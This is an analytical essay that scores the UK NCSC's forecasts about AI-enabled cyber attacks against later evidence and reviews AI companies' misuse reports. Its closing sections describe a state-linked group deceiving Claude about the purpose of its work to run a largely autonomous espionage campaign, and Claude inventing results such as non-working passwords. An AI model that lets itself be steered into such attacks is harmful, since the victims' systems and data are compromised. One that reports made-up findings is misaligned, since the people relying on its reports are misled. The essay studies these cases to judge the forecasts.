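Counts from public databases of AI incidents depend on the same things, although they seem to offer a more direct measure. The AI Incident Database accepts events in which someone alleges that an AI system played a part in a harm or near harm. Members of the public submit cases and editors decide which to include. The harm doesn't have to be deliberate, so the database can include both self-driving car accidents and deepfake scams.

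Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, used this database to count 123 incidents in 2023. The next edition counted 233 in 2024 and reported a 56 per cent increase, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. Measured from the original count of 123, the increase would be 89 per cent. The 2023 count most likely grew because editors had added older cases in the meantime. The 2024 count was probably incomplete too, so a fair comparison would use the number of incidents the editors had found by the same point after each year ended.

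The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news stories. It separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The software covers far more news than volunteers could read, but the count may rise simply because journalists write more about AI.

Neither database can show by itself whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use. If twice as many people use it and incidents double, the risk per user hasn't changed, although the total harm may have. Incidents also vary in severity, and a single entry might describe one fake photograph or a fraud with thousands of victims. Before using a database to score a threat assessment, a checker should pick out the deliberate attacks and weight them by the harm they did.

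### Choosing a comparison group

Figures from other countries can help show whether a rise has a local cause. *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC NZ), reports 1,249 incidents, and the agency's *Quarter Two Cyber Security Insights 2026* (2026) reports 1,129. July to September 2026 was then its busiest quarter in two years, according to its *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026). The ICO's record came in the same three months, which makes a purely British cause, such as a new reporting habit, less likely. It doesn't show that AI was the cause, because new criminal gangs can also attack both countries.

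The rise in Britain can also be compared with the rise worldwide. The security company Sophos told Martin that gangs had named about 350 British victims in 2026, up by roughly 50 per cent, while the global increase was closer to 25 per cent. At the global rate of increase, the British total would have been about 290, so around half of the British increase needs an explanation specific to Britain. Criminals everywhere can use AI, so it is a weak explanation for that half unless they have some reason to use it more against British targets.

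For a new kind of event there is no obvious group, but a checker can often split the event into a familiar part and a new one. In the NCSC's ransomware forecast for 2028, the familiar part is ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure and the new part is AI-powered malware. In the year to August 2024 the agency handled 13 nationally significant ransomware incidents, though not all were on critical infrastructure. Suppose, for illustration, that eight ransomware attacks on such infrastructure are expected before the deadline, and that each independently has a chance s of using AI-powered malware. The probability of at least one is then roughly:

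Probability = 1 − e^(−8s)

If s is 10 per cent, the probability is 55 per cent. To reach 85 per cent, the middle of the British band for "highly likely", s has to be about 24 per cent. An analyst who thinks criminals will use such malware in one attack in ten should therefore not call the event highly likely, unless they also expect many more attacks.

The analyst could estimate s from how quickly criminals adopted earlier hacking tools after researchers showed that they worked. A broad group of tools gives more cases, but a narrower one, such as tools that were also cheap and needed little skill, resembles AI more closely. If the two groups give very different estimates, the analyst should publish both.

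### When AI changes faster than the base rate

One objection is that AI is improving so quickly that past rates are nearly useless. Martin reported that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". By November, big software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. A forecast based on the average of earlier years would have been far too low.

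However, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of such flaws. AI may change how quickly people find flaws long before it changes how many companies suffer attacks, because criminals also need time to choose victims, break in and collect the money. The old rate of attacks may therefore remain a useful baseline after the old rate of finding flaws has stopped being one.

Analysts can take the objection seriously and still use baselines. They should state the base rate first, then explain how far they depart from it and why. For example, the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. The largest percentage increase in nationally significant incidents in the table was 129 per cent, in 2025. To beat that, the count would have to rise from 80 to at least 184 in the year to August 2027. An increase that large occurred in one of the past four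 years, so a crude base rate is 25 per cent. An analyst might raise this to 60 per cent because AI helps attackers find flaws in software connected to the internet.

A checker can score both the base rate and the adjusted forecast. If the count reaches 184, the base rate has a Brier penalty of 0.56 and the adjusted forecast 0.16, so the adjustment helped. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.06 and 0.36 respectively, and the analyst would have done better by keeping the base rate.

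The analyst's reason can also be tested. Constantin reported that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the latest review began with flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. If AI is helping attackers mainly by finding flaws, the share that begins with public-facing software should grow. If serious incidents reach 184 because criminals stole more passwords, the analyst will score well despite having explained the rise poorly.

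Scoring many adjustments would also test the objection that AI has made past rates useless. If it has, forecasts that depart from those rates should score much better than the base rates alone. If an agency repeatedly raises its probabilities because of AI and scores worse as a result, it is overestimating how quickly attackers start using new tools.

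## Britain's 2024 and 2025 AI cyber assessments, scored judgement by judgement

The NCSC's assessments of January 2024 and May 2025 suit these methods because they use a probability yardstick and date many of their judgements. The 2024 assessment's period ended on 24 January 2026. The 2025 assessment's period will not have ended by December 2026 on either reading of "to 2027", so a checker that month can record that a predicted event has happened, but not yet that a prediction has failed.

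Anyone writing resolution criteria now has also read about the attacks of 2026, which is a reason to use both a strict and a lenient standard again. This time, an event that came late doesn't count under either standard, because the forecasts had dates.

The verdicts in the next two tables are the strict ones.

### The 2024 judgements

These five items come from the NCSC's January 2024 assessment:

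| Exact words | Probability | Deadline | Resolution criteria | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI "will almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" | 95% to just under 100% | 24 January 2026 | More attacks, and more harmful ones, than there would have been without AI | British counts moved in different directions, and none isolates AI | Cannot be decided |
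| "More advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025" | 25–35% | 31 December 2024 | AI produced advanced malware for a real attack, or ran most of one | No well-documented case by the deadline | Did not happen |
| "No significant breakthrough in transformative AI" (an assumption) | None | 24 January 2026 | No AI system surpassed people at most intellectual tasks | No such system by the deadline | Held, but not a forecast |
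| Gains in areas such as malware will "highly likely be restricted to existing threat actors that are already capable" | 80–90% | "Near term" | Novices gained nothing from AI in these areas | The document contradicts itself | Cannot be decided |
| The sale of AI tools by criminals and companies "will almost certainly make improved capability available" to other criminals and to states | 95% to just under 100% | "2025 and beyond", read as 31 December 2025 | AI-enabled hacking tools were on the market | Such tools were available by May 2025 | Happened |

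The most prominent forecast, about the volume and impact of attacks, is also one of the hardest to score. Reports of attacks fell while nationally significant incidents more than tripled, and nobody knows what either count would have been without AI.

Officials soon began to write as if the forecast had come true. The NCSC (2024) stated in its annual review for 2024 that criminals were "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks". It made almost the same claim in a press release for its chief executive's first major speech, and cited the January assessment in the next sentence. That assessment can't show what criminals did during the rest of the year, so neither statement confirms the forecast.

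The analysts didn't define "more advanced uses", though they gave the example of advanced malware, which the most capable states might make. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 would probably qualify, since AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in each operation, according to ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems. But the campaign happened in September 2025, more than eight months too late. In May 2025, though, the NCSC thought attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" to find and exploit flaws. If so, some of them had probably started before January, and a lenient adjudicator could call that an advanced use.

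This judgement was less dismissive than people may remember. It put the chance of advanced uses within just over eleven months at roughly 30 per cent. If the monthly chance of a first case had stayed constant, the cumulative chance would have reached about 53 per cent by the end of the assessment's two years. An advanced attack in late 2025 was therefore compatible with the judgement.

The other forecasts can be scored only if the assumption about transformative AI held. The glossary's example is a system that learns to surpass human capabilities in most intellectual tasks, and no developer had one by January 2026. "Significant breakthrough" could mean something less, and the models did improve greatly in those two years. However, the analysts said a breakthrough mattered because it could change how attackers develop malware and exploit unknown flaws, and in May 2025 they still expected the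 most important change in that area to come later. It is therefore reasonable to say the assumption held and to score the rest.

The judgement about already capable attackers can't be scored fairly because the agency's text and table contradict each other, and it is unclear which one the agency meant. In the text, the analysts wrote that any limited gains in malware, exploits and similar work would highly likely go only to people who were already capable. But their table of expected uplift gives novices a "moderate uplift (from low base)" in malware and exploits, and organised criminals only a "minimal uplift". If novices got better at writing malware, the table would be right and the text wrong.

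The judgement about markets was much safer, because it could fail only if software companies and criminals stopped selling better tools. By May 2025 the agency was describing AI-enabled commercial tools for penetration testing (hacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses). Its analysts expected criminals to get round the safeguards on these tools.

### The 2025 judgements

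When Pat McFadden presented the second assessment in May 2025, he described it as a declassified intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported. A secret version may therefore define terms that the public one leaves vague. These are five of the published judgements, each of which has until the start or end of 2027:

| Exact words | Probability | Resolution criteria | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
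| AI "will almost certainly reduce this further" (the time between disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation) | 95% to just under 100% | The median time is shorter than in early 2025, and AI is part of the reason | Claims that it is still shrinking, without figures | Not yet due |
| For skilled attackers, AI "will highly likely enhance zero-day discovery and exploitation techniques to 2027" | 80–90% | Attackers use a previously unknown flaw that AI helped them find | AI has found such flaws, but without a clear public link to attackers | Not yet due |
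| AI tools "will highly likely expand access to AI-enabled intrusion capability" | 80–90% | More kinds of attacker use AI tools to break into real networks | NCSC and FBI warnings in autumn 2026 | Happened |
| "Skilled cyber actors will highly likely be using AI-enabled automation" for evasion and scalability | 80–90% | Automation helps skilled attackers to hide as well as to attack more targets | Attacks are faster and cheaper, but conspicuous | Not yet due |
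| "Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" are "unlikely to 2027" | 25–35% | AI breaks into a defended network and does damage, with no human instructions after the choice of target | Three competing claims in 2026 | Not yet due |

**Faster exploitation.** The analysts wrote in 2024 that the time between a security update and attacks on computers without it was "already reducing", and in 2025 that it had "shrunk to days". They gave no average, so a fall from, say, six days to five would make the 2025 forecast correct. The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in an article about the Five Eyes that the window "continues to narrow", but gave no figures. Another sentence in the article closely follows the NCSC's 2025 assessment, so the firm may have been repeating the forecast rather than confirming it.

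Researchers can easily get this measurement wrong. Suppose that every year attackers exploit half of a group of flaws five days after disclosure and the other half after 95 days, an average of 50 days. A researcher who checks the newest group 30 days after disclosure will see only the first half and report an average of five days. Attackers will therefore seem to be getting faster, unless the researcher follows every flaw for the same length of time.

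The researcher also has to decide how to count flaws that attackers used before anyone disclosed them. Recording the time from disclosure to exploitation as negative can pull the average below zero, while leaving these flaws out ignores the fastest attackers. AI also changes which flaws become public. If software companies use it to find and disclose thousands of obscure flaws that nobody attacks, the share of disclosed flaws exploited within a week could fall even as attackers get faster.

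**Unknown flaws.** A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix yet and that the maker may not know about. In late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to install updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that ABC News described as vital to 70 per cent of websites. Edinburgh City Council took its website offline, according to O'Sullivan. The British government has also tried AI on its own networks. Martin reported that it expanded a four-week pilot and that the project found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

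This is strong evidence that AI can find serious flaws, but the forecast was about hostile hackers. NCSC staff wrote in November that none of the weaknesses attacked in the recent AI-assisted incidents was new. That is also weak evidence against the forecast, because the forecast concerns skilled attackers who can adapt or build their own models and have every reason to hide a valuable zero-day. A lenient adjudicator would say the event had happened, while a strict one would wait for more evidence.

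**Wider access.** The evidence for this judgement is better. Martin reported on 24 November that people using AI agents had attacked organisations in several sectors. NCSC staff attributed this largely to widely available hacking software, designed for testing defences, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these tools, and someone reportedly used it to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The FBI's warning is especially useful because the FBI did not make the forecast.

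The NCSC's "marked rise" is weaker evidence of how common such attacks are, because the agency gave no number. Its staff also noted that the tools are noisy, meaning they leave easily spotted traces, so investigators probably catch a larger share of these attacks than of quiet attacks carried out by people. This hardly matters for a forecast that more kinds of attacker will get the tools, but would matter a lot for a forecast about the proportion of attacks that use AI.

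**Evasion and scale.** The same evidence supports the judgement about skilled attackers on scale but not on evasion. Automation lets people attack more targets with few resources, but the noise it generates suggests that they are easier to notice, at least for now. The NCSC warned that future tools may be stealthier. A lenient adjudicator could accept the judgement because scale has increased, but a strict one would have to wait for evidence of evasion. The NCSC should have forecast the two separately, each with its own probability.

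**Full automation.** Researchers reported three attacks as firsts in 2026. A strict adjudicator can reject all three as not advanced enough, but a lenient one would accept at least one.

The AI Security Institute's experiment, which led to the NCSC's post of 1 December, complicates this further. Two models solved the institute's hardest test range, a practice network for hacking exercises. The institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* says staff there had earlier reported rapid progress on "realistic attack scenarios". If the "development" of an automated attack only means building a system that could carry one out, an adjudicator might decide on this evidence that the event had happened.

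A checker should record test-range results separately from evidence of criminal use. The test range shows what models can do on a network that researchers built and gave them permission to attack, but not whether criminals have access to the same models, whether they trust them to work unsupervised, or whether a victim's staff would notice an attack in time. Ability and use can change at different speeds, so an agency should give a separate probability for each.

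### The scores

Here are the Brier penalties for the eight judgements that either standard can decide, using the middle of each probability band:

| Judgement | Stated probability | Strict penalty | Lenient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| More and worse attacks | 0.975 | Not scored | 0.0006 |
| Advanced uses before 2025 | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |
| Better tools on the market | 0.975 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
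| Faster exploitation | 0.975 | Not scored | 0.0006 |
| AI-found zero-days | 0.85 | Not scored | 0.0225 |
| Wider access | 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Evasion and scale | 0.85 | Not scored | 0.0225 |
| Fully automated attacks | 0.30 | Not scored | 0.4900 |
| **Average** | | **0.038** | **0.131** |

Both averages are well below the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50 per cent. Using the ends of the bands instead of the middle gives 0.02 to 0.06 under the strict standard and 0.11 to 0.16 under the lenient one, so the choice of standard affects the averages more than the choice of point within each band.

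But the strict score covers only three judgements, so one more verdict could change it considerably. If an adjudicator decided that the forecast of more and worse attacks had failed because reports fell, its penalty would be 0.95 and the average would rise to 0.27, worse than giving every judgement a 50 per cent chance.

The strict score will also change when the 2025 deadlines pass. If faster exploitation, AI-found zero-days and evasion all come true, the average over seven judgements will be 0.036 without a fully automated advanced attack and 0.093 with one. Which average applies depends on what "advanced" means.

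A harder test is to compare the NCSC with someone who knows little about hacking. This person gives a 90 per cent chance to anything that continues an existing trend and 10 per cent to anything new. Advanced uses and fully automated attacks are new, and the other six judgements continue trends:

| Standard | NCSC | Simple rule | NCSC's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.038 | 0.010 | −2.8 |
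| Lenient | 0.131 | 0.210 | 0.38 |

The simple rule scores much better than the analysts under the strict standard, because nothing new happened by that standard and the rule gave that outcome a higher probability. Under the lenient standard two new developments did happen, and the analysts score better because they gave them a 30 per cent chance, compared with the rule's 10. Whether the analysts' expertise added anything therefore depends almost entirely on how those two "unlikely" judgements are scored.

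The rule's numbers are arbitrary, and nobody wrote them down in 2024. If they were 80 and 20 per cent, the rule would score 0.040 under the strict standard, about the same as the NCSC, and 0.190 under the lenient one. That comparison is better for the agency, but it still doesn't show much skill under the strict standard.

### How safe judgements improve the score

Three of the eight judgements use the words "almost certainly", and all three are about trends that had already begun. Attackers were already using AI in January 2024, criminals were already selling hacking as a service, and the time before exploitation was already getting shorter. Without these three judgements, the lenient score rises from 0.131 to 0.21.

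The effect would be much larger if a checker scored everything in the two documents. The analysts used "almost certain" or "almost certainly" nine times in 2024 and 19 times in 2025, which comes to about 22 claims without repeats. At least eight of these describe the present or state outright that something will continue or go further. For example, the analysts wrote in 2025 that skilled attackers "will almost certainly continue to experiment" with automation. Others are closer to advice, such as the claim that organisations using AI will almost certainly need to keep their security up to date.

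If the 19 claims not in the table also came true, adding them would cut the lenient score from 0.131 to about 0.04. The agency would appear three times as accurate, even though its two poor results would be unchanged.

Even a perfect record on these claims would be weak evidence of good calibration. An agency whose "almost certain" claims came true only 90 per cent of the time in the long run would still have about a one in ten chance of getting all 22 right, if the claims were independent. The true chance is probably higher, because most of the claims depend on AI continuing to improve and so aren't independent.

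A judgement that something is very unlikely can be just as safe. In 2025 the analysts saw only a "remote chance" of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. Hardly anyone would have disagreed, because universal access would have to include every sole trader and village school. The judgements most worth checking are those on which informed people disagreed, and "unlikely to 2027" is one of the few in either document.

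### What changed in 2026

The NCSC's third assessment came out with its annual review in November 2026. This comparison combines the agency's own summary in the review, press accounts of both documents and a judgement from June:

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | 2026, looking to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of attacks | More volume and impact: "almost certainly" | More volume and impact: "highly likely" | More speed, scale and efficiency: "highly likely" |
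| Known flaws | AI "highly likely" to make the race to fix them harder | AI will "almost certainly" help attackers to exploit them | "Likely" exploitation at scale across critical infrastructure |
| Ransomware | AI will "likely contribute" to the threat | No separate forecast | "Highly likely" attack on infrastructure with AI-powered malware |
| States | Already using AI | Only the most capable can use its full potential in the near term | "Highly likely" routine use by China, Russia and others |
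| Full automation | No forecast | "Unlikely" | Attackers expected mainly to speed up existing techniques |

The agency has raised its ransomware forecast the most. The earlier wording, "contribute", could have meant almost anything, but the new forecast refers to an attack on critical infrastructure, which people could recognise. The forecast about states has also broadened, from what a few highly capable governments could do to what several will do routinely.

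The forecast about scale seems to have moved the other way, towards less confidence. The middle of the band fell from 97.5 per cent in 2024 to 85 per cent in 2026, so the stated chance of being wrong rose sixfold. Yet NCSC staff reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in the same month. The change may be less real than it looks, because the NCSC wrote about volume and impact in 2024 and about speed, scale and efficiency in 2026. The 2025 assessment is inconsistent too. Its summary says AI will "almost certainly" make intrusions more effective, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity", while the text below calls a rise in volume and impact only "highly likely". An agency that lowers a probability should explain why, so that readers can tell whether its judgement has changed or only its wording.

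According to Constantin, the review still uses "almost certain" for the claim that AI will act as a "force multiplier", meaning that it will make attackers more effective with the skills they already have. As before, the review reserves near certainty for claims that are hard to refute.

The agency's judgements about known flaws have become less confident but bolder. Computer Weekly reported its June judgement that attackers will "likely" exploit old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure by 2028. In 2025 the agency was almost certain of a weaker claim, that AI would improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws. A bolder claim can be just as alarming at a lower probability, so the two judgements can't be compared by their probability words alone.

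The analysts may have changed how much emphasis they put on unknown flaws. In 2025 they judged it highly likely that AI's most significant effect on cyber security would come from finding and exploiting flaws. The 2026 report, as ABC News described it, forecasts that attackers will use AI more to scale up familiar tactics than to find new vulnerabilities. Both can be true, since attackers can use AI to exploit known flaws.

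Press accounts include no new probability for a fully automated attack, but that is not enough to conclude that the NCSC has dropped the forecast. The agency could clear this up by publishing a list of its old judgements and marking each one as kept, changed or withdrawn.

The review also makes a new claim, that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, had recently warned that AI was likely to help attackers more in the short term. The two views are compatible if the defenders' advantage comes later, but "remain" suggests that defenders already have it. Nobody can score either claim without a date or a measure of advantage.

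### Two judgements in scorable form

The ransomware forecast needs a definition of "AI-powered", a firm deadline and a rule about evidence. One version would be:

> Before 1 January 2028, a ransomware attack will lock data or interrupt a service at a British organisation in a sector officially designated as critical infrastructure. By 1 July 2028, the NCSC or two unconnected security firms will publish evidence that the malware used an AI model during the attack to choose its actions or change its code. This forecast has a 60 per cent probability.

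This excludes malware that a person wrote beforehand with a chatbot's help. If the analysts meant to include it, they should make a second forecast with a higher probability, because it is far easier for a criminal to get help writing code than to build malware that queries a model during an attack. The extra six months allow time for an investigation.

The probability is lower than the original 85 per cent because somebody must also detect the AI and publish the evidence. If the event has an 85 per cent chance of happening, and a 70 per cent chance of leading to published evidence if it does, the chance of both is about 60 per cent. The 70 per cent is illustrative, and should be higher if the analysts expect several attacks, since one published case would be enough. An agency that added the evidence rule but kept "highly likely" would be making a stronger forecast than it intended.

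The judgement that China, Russia and other states will "routinely" use AI is harder to rewrite, because much of the evidence is secret. Adjudicators with security clearance could settle this version:

> Adjudicators from outside the NCSC will draw a random sample of 50 cyber operations from 2027 that the agency attributes to the Chinese state. There is an 85 per cent probability that they will find evidence in at least 25 of them that the attackers used AI for at least one step.

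Russia would need a separate forecast, as would each of the "other nation states" the analysts had in mind. "Routinely" now means in at least half of operations. The analysts might prefer a threshold of a fifth or nine tenths, but they would have to specify one.

A sample can mislead when the true share is close to the threshold. If the attackers left evidence of AI in 60 per cent of all their operations, a random sample of 50 would include at least 25 such cases about 94 per cent of the time, but if the share were 50 per cent, that would fall to about 56 per cent. The adjudicators should therefore publish the count as well as the verdict, so that readers can see whether it was 26 or 45. They should also report how many cases they could not classify, since a skilled intelligence service may use AI to plan an operation and leave no trace of it on the victim's computers.

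## What AI companies reported about misuse of their own models

AI companies mostly describe people they have already caught, unlike the NCSC's analysts, who mostly try to predict what attackers will do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) consists of ten case studies of scams, hacking and propaganda by users whose accounts the company had banned.

The companies usually make their few forecasts in passing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) predicted that the attackers' techniques would "doubtless be used by many more attackers". Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) said that other businesses with AI models "will likely face" attempts to copy them "in the near future". Neither company gave a deadline or a percentage, so neither forecast can be proven wrong. The companies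 also seldom say in advance what would count as a serious worsening, apart from the thresholds that some set for biological risk.

A checker can still track how each company's account changed, and in particular when the company stopped saying that AI mainly helps attackers do familiar things faster.

### OpenAI on propaganda

In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert influence operations that had used its models, none of which relied on AI alone. Ben Nimmo, one of its investigators, said AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, getting the material in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI rated the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a campaign confined to one community or platform, to 6, for one that provokes a policy response or violence. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence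 Ops* reported that none scored above 2.

OpenAI has said much the same since. In October 2025, it found attackers adding AI to their existing methods "rather than building new workflows around AI". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) noted that operations that all used AI content had achieved very different results. Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models* attributed the differences in attention largely to the accounts' size and reach.

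In October 2026, OpenAI reached the same conclusion about two more elaborate campaigns, writing that both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. In one, Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these recruits produced much of the centre's research themselves, while the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. In the other, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

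NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that OpenAI investigated the operators' claims of success and found that stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. The AI-written comments from the Iranian campaign got few likes or replies. These findings fit the argument sceptics made about the 2024 elections, that reaching voters is harder than making fakes. But nobody knows how many articles the seven invented journalists would have placed without ChatGPT, so AI's contribution is unmeasured.

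### Google's changing account

Google has changed its description more often. In January 2025, its threat intelligence group found that attackers were using its Gemini models "mostly for productivity gains", as Google later summarised it. On 5 November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had gone further and were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". The evidence was malware that could change its behaviour while running. But a shorter Google post (2025) from the same day described attackers as "experimenting" with such operations. These words could describe anything from one trial run to routine use, so a checker would want to know how many victims there were.

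In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described "productivity gains". In May, Google reported "industrial-scale" use of AI. It also reported an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit that its analysts believed someone had developed with AI. They thought finding it early may have prevented its use. If so, the case supports a forecast that attackers would develop such exploits, but not a forecast that they would use them on a victim.

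In September, the analysts described "highly autonomous systems" that could make decisions without human oversight, according to Gizmodo. In one case, attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud service and then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* took its title from a remark by Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist. The remark is an assumption, so a checker shouldn't count it as evidence that all threat actors use AI.

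Google announced in November that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Mancini (2026) reported in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that the threat had reached "Stage 5" on the company's scale, at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Because Stage 5 still involves a human, anyone scoring the NCSC's forecast about full automation needs evidence on individual attacks as well as the headline claim.

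Hultquist also said that the attackers were exploiting unfixed problems "with much greater speed and scale" rather than using groundbreaking methods. Google made a similar point in January 2025. An AI system can run most of an attack without doing anything new, so a checker should score forecasts about autonomy separately from forecasts about novelty.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's account of how hackers used AI changed in November 2025, the same month as Google's. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, recalled that in March 2025 hackers were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. By the summer some were using Claude during break-ins, but people still directed the work. In November, Anthropic reported what it believed was the first large cyberattack that AI had carried out mostly without human intervention.

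Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

Anthropic's central claim was that AI had independently done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from scouting to attack and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic inferred the percentage from the pace, number and pattern of requests. The day after publication, it corrected its summary, which had given the rate as "thousands of requests per second"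 when it was often several per second.

The percentage also depends on what counts as work. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports Klein as saying that the hardest part was building the software that organised Claude's tasks, and that people had done this. Suppose the attacks took 100 hours of work, of which AI did 85, but people had first spent 400 hours on the software. AI's share of the total would be 17 per cent. Klein also estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. This is a better indication of uplift than the percentage, though it is only an estimate.

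News reports both overstated and understated the group's success. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was roughly the number it had targeted. *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, from heise online, said the attack was ultimately prevented, when in fact some break-ins succeeded.

Security researchers objected mainly to the missing evidence. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that help others recognise it. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that without them, defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of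 the American cyber security agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up, or how often people had to step in. The Stack contrasted the report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which gave technical details about a different group it believed was using AI.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives or the claim itself. One called the report a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence, though he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released its own open models. Dan Tentler, a security company founder, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than anyone else, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Anthropic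 said the attackers managed this by deceiving Claude about the purpose of the work. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated.

Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others it had agreements with. This may have helped those organisations protect themselves, but it gave the public no evidence to check. Klein also agreed that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

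The campaign doesn't count against a forecast that such attacks would not be fully automated, because people approved the attacks and the thefts of data. If the critics are right that AI did less than Anthropic claimed, the campaign was even further from full automation, so the verdict is the same either way. The dispute would matter a great deal for a forecast that AI would do most of the work. Even if AI did 90 per cent of the work, the attackers were not necessarily nine tenths of the way to full automation, because the remaining decisions may be the hardest to hand over. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its findings. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

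### Anthropic's claims in 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that this way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". AI had carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described, though people still chose targets and reviewed stolen data. This time Anthropic published some indicators of compromise, and snippets of code and prompts, according to WDBO. Easterly had asked for this sort of detail about the 2025 campaign.

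Two of the cases are relevant to British forecasts from 2025. In one, a Russian espionage group used AI to keep its malware from being detected. The NCSC had called it highly likely that skilled attackers would use AI automation for both evasion and scale, but evidence of evasion had been missing. A strict adjudicator who accepts Anthropic's account could now judge that the forecast came true, which would lower the NCSC's strict average from 0.038 to 0.034. The adjudicator might reasonably want a second source, but only Anthropic can see what the group asked Claude to do.

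In the other case, Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a security product and confirmed them in their own laboratory. This links attackers to flaws that AI helped find, but a laboratory test would not count under a strict rule requiring attackers to use such a flaw against a victim.

### How selection can bias a score

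A company can find things on its own platform that nobody else would. Nimmo told Axios that OpenAI could connect a set of tweets with articles on news sites only because it had seen the operators use AI for both (*OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools*, 2025). KPBS (2025) reported that another Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write its own performance review.

But each company sees only part of what attackers do. OpenAI has found that attackers increasingly use several companies' models. The most careful may use none of them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own system than to use Claude. If such a group used a private model to run a fully automated attack, no AI company would see it, and the NCSC's "unlikely" forecast might score better than it should. Cases can also be overcounted,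 because a group that uses three companies' models may appear in three reports and make a forecast of rising cases look better than it was. Google can partly avoid these problems because it also draws on Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins.

The choice of cases can also mislead. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it had found. In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If only 1 per cent of them had run nearly autonomous attacks, a report could still cover only those accounts, about eight in all. That report would rightly confirm a forecast that somebody would run such an attack, but it would make a forecast that most attackers would do so look far more accurate than it was.

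Picking the most striking cases can create a false trend. If a company bans twice as many people as last year and again publishes its ten most advanced cases, those cases will probably look more advanced even if the typical attacker hasn't changed. A similar problem affects Anthropic's claim, reported by CyberScoop, that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. To test it, a checker would also need to know how many lone criminals tried the same things with AI and failed.

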